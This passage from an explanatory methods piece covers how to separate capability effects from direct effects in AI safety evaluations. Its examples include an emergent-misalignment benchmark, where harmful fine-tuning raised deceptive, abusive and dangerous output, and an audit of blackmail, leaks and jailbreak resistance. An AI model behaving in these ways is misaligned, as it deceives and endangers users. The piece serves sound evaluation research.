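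The shift is the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful fine-tuning and −0.023 in the controls, so the harmful answers, not further training alone, caused most of the change.

The insecure-code dataset, the only one without a closely matched control, shows why matching matters. Its control was secure code, but fewer than 5% of the prompts were the same. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on the secure code, so Domingues and colleagues suspect that part of its shift after training on insecure code came from code training in general. They also ran each fine-tuning only once, so their margins of error do not cover differences between runs.

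A second design varies capability separately from the method. Many models can reason for longer before they answer if the developer gives them a larger reasoning budget, meaning a higher limit on the text they may write while working out an answer. A tester can run both copies of the model at a smaller and a larger budget. Suppose that in the running example the larger budget adds 2 points of capability:

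| Copy | Reasoning budget | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | Smaller | 0 | 0 |
| Without the method | Larger | 2 | 6 |
| With the method | Smaller | 2 | 8 |

When both copies have a capability of 2, the one with the method is 2 points safer, which is the direct effect. Hidden effort can't distort this comparison because both copies come from the same base model. A tester could also reduce the trained copy's budget until its capability returned to 0 and compare it with the untrained copy at the smaller budget. If the two comparisons differ, the method's direct effect depends on capability.

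This design relies on an assumption that Small states for analyses of this kind, that every way of setting the mediator to a given value leads to the same outcome. Here it means that a point of capability from longer reasoning must add as much safety as a point from training. This may be false, because longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful. If this made the larger budget raise safety by 7 points instead of 6, the tester would put the direct effect at 1 instead of 2. The tester can check the assumption by raising capability in another way, such as giving the model a search tool. If a point of capability from the tool adds a different amount of safety than a point from longer reasoning, the single capability score combines causes that affect safety differently.

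A third design compares groups in which the method raises capability by different amounts. Suppose developers assign the method at random among small models and among large ones, and it raises capability by 3 points in small models and by 1 in large ones. In the running example, safety rises by 2 + 3 × 3 = 11 points in small models and 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 in large ones. Small models gain 2 more points of capability and 6 more points of safety than large ones, so b is 6 / 2 = 3, and the direct effect is 5 − 3 = 2. This works even with hidden effort, because it uses only randomised comparisons.

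Small sets out the general version, an instrumental-variable method. Its main condition is that the direct effect and b have the same average in both groups. If the direct effect were 4 in small models and 2 in large ones, safety would rise by 13 and 5 points respectively, and the analyst would conclude that b is 4 and the direct effect is 1, both of which are wrong. Capability must also not tend to be higher in the models whose safety benefits most from it. The safety method must raise capability by clearly different amounts in the two groups, or the estimate becomes unreliable.

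### The agent-benchmark audit

The audit by Wang and colleagues contains both adjusted and unadjusted figures, which measure different things. The largest adjusted correlation is +0.72, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks.

The +0.72 measures how far two tests agree among models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA. It is neither a direct nor a total effect, because the analysis includes no safety method and neither test score causes the other. Adjusting is reasonable for measuring agreement, since the two tests could agree only because both depend on general knowledge. But if knowledge also makes models better at refusing harmful requests, the adjustment removes some real agreement too.

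The adjustment can't have changed the jailbreak ranking much. That ranking's correlation with the composite was only +0.08, so the composite explains less than 1% of its variance. The adjustment may have mattered more for AgentHarm, but readers can't see the difference because the main results table lists only the adjusted correlation for this pair.

Wang and colleagues call the result "convergent evidence", meaning that two tests of the same thing agree, and say that it is not evidence of general safety. The interval around the correlation runs from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resample developers. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 on safety, the correlation would be +0.46 and the interval would include zero. AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so a lack of skill might have produced some of the agreement. But when they replaced the score with a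 measure of how often models refused, the correlation was still +0.67.

The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks is −0.44 in the first panel (interval −0.85 to +0.09) and −0.16 in the larger one (−0.54 to +0.22). The larger panel includes the first, and the 19 new models alone gave +0.07. These estimates are imprecise and unadjusted. Reading them as the total effect of capability assumes that no common cause, such as a developer's safety work, affects both capability and avoidance.

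Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the common causes. The correlation was +0.71 among Anthropic's models and +0.59 among OpenAI's, but −0.90 among Qwen's and −1.00 among Mistral's. With only four to eight models per developer, these figures are too noisy to show whether capability affects developers' models differently. The researchers call the finding exploratory and dependent on the panel.

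### The emergent-misalignment benchmark

Domingues and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning made models less capable. They averaged the change in score on three tests of science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. They flag a result as "potentially confounded" if capability falls by more than 5 percentage points and misbehaviour rises. Two models met both conditions on average over the 13 datasets.

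| Model | Change in capability | Shift toward misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.67 points | 0.565 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.85 points | 0.217 |

Capability is not a confounder here. Each comparison starts from the same model, so capability can't have influenced which copy got the fine-tuning. The fall in capability is a result of the fine-tuning, and if it affects behaviour, it is a mediator:

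fine-tuning → capability → misbehaviour, with a further arrow from fine-tuning to misbehaviour

The published shifts are not adjusted for capability, so they estimate the total effect of fine-tuning. But the researchers define emergent misalignment as a change in behaviour that does not come from a loss of capability, so they want something close to a direct effect. The flag is a useful warning that the published figure may also include the effect of capability loss.

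Losing capability may also change a model's scores without changing how it is disposed to behave. For four of the eight behaviours, including hallucination and deception, the judges compare each answer with a reference. A model that has forgotten a fact can therefore look deceptive. This is less likely for the other four. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.644 on abusive content and 0.643 on dangerous content, and forgetting facts would not obviously make a model abusive.

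The researchers checked whether capability loss explained the shifts on the four reference-based behaviours. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, capability change had a correlation of −0.27 with the shift in hallucination and correlations closer to zero with the other three shifts. This check is weak because a harsher dataset could increase both capability loss and misbehaviour even if neither affected the other.

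The comparison with controls is stronger. Harmful fine-tuning lowered capability by 1.36 points on average, while the controls gained 0.14. The average shift on the four behaviours was 0.261 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. The 1.5-point difference in capability could explain this gap of 0.284 only if each lost point added about 0.19 to the shift. At that rate, Gemma-3-4B would have reached the maximum shift of 1, but its average on these behaviours was about 0.27. Domingues and colleagues conclude that capability loss does not appear to account for the shifts, but say they can't fully rule it out.

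Gemma's results also give a rough upper limit on how much of Ministral's shift came from capability loss. If capability loss caused all of Gemma's shift of 0.217, each lost point added about 0.037. At that rate, Ministral's loss of 6.67 points would account for about 0.25 of its shift and leave about 0.32. The limit is rough because the two models may respond differently to capability loss.

### What to put in the report

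Readers need the unadjusted and adjusted figures side by side, with the assumptions behind both. "Unadjusted" here means not adjusted for anything the method has changed. If developers chose which models got the method, the analyst should still adjust for whatever guided the choice, such as capability before training.

The table uses this format for the running example with hidden effort and for Ministral-3-14B. Positive numbers mean safer behaviour in the running example and more misbehaviour in Ministral-3-14B.

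| Item | Running example | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram assumed | method → capability → safety, and method → safety | fine-tuning → capability → misbehaviour, and fine-tuning → misbehaviour |
| Comparison | Models with and without the method, assigned at random | The same model before and after fine-tuning |
| Unadjusted difference | 8 points | 0.565 |
| Question it answers | How much safer does the method make a model? | How much worse does the model behave after fine-tuning? |
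| Change in capability | +2 points | −6.67 percentage points |
| Adjusted difference | −4 points | About 0.32, using Gemma's rate |
| Question it answers | How much does the method add other than through capability, if no hidden cause affects both scores? | How much worse does the model behave for reasons other than lost capability, if Gemma's rate applies? |
| What would bring the adjusted figure to zero | Hidden causes behind 2 of the 6 points of safety that go with each point of capability | A shift of about 0.085 for each lost point of capability |

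The analyst should also state which abilities the capability score leaves out.

The analyst would have to leave several rows blank for the correlation of +0.72 in the agent-benchmark audit, because the study compares test scores without testing a method. It examines whether AgentHarm and the jailbreak test rank models in a similar order after adjusting for the models' MMLU and GPQA scores.
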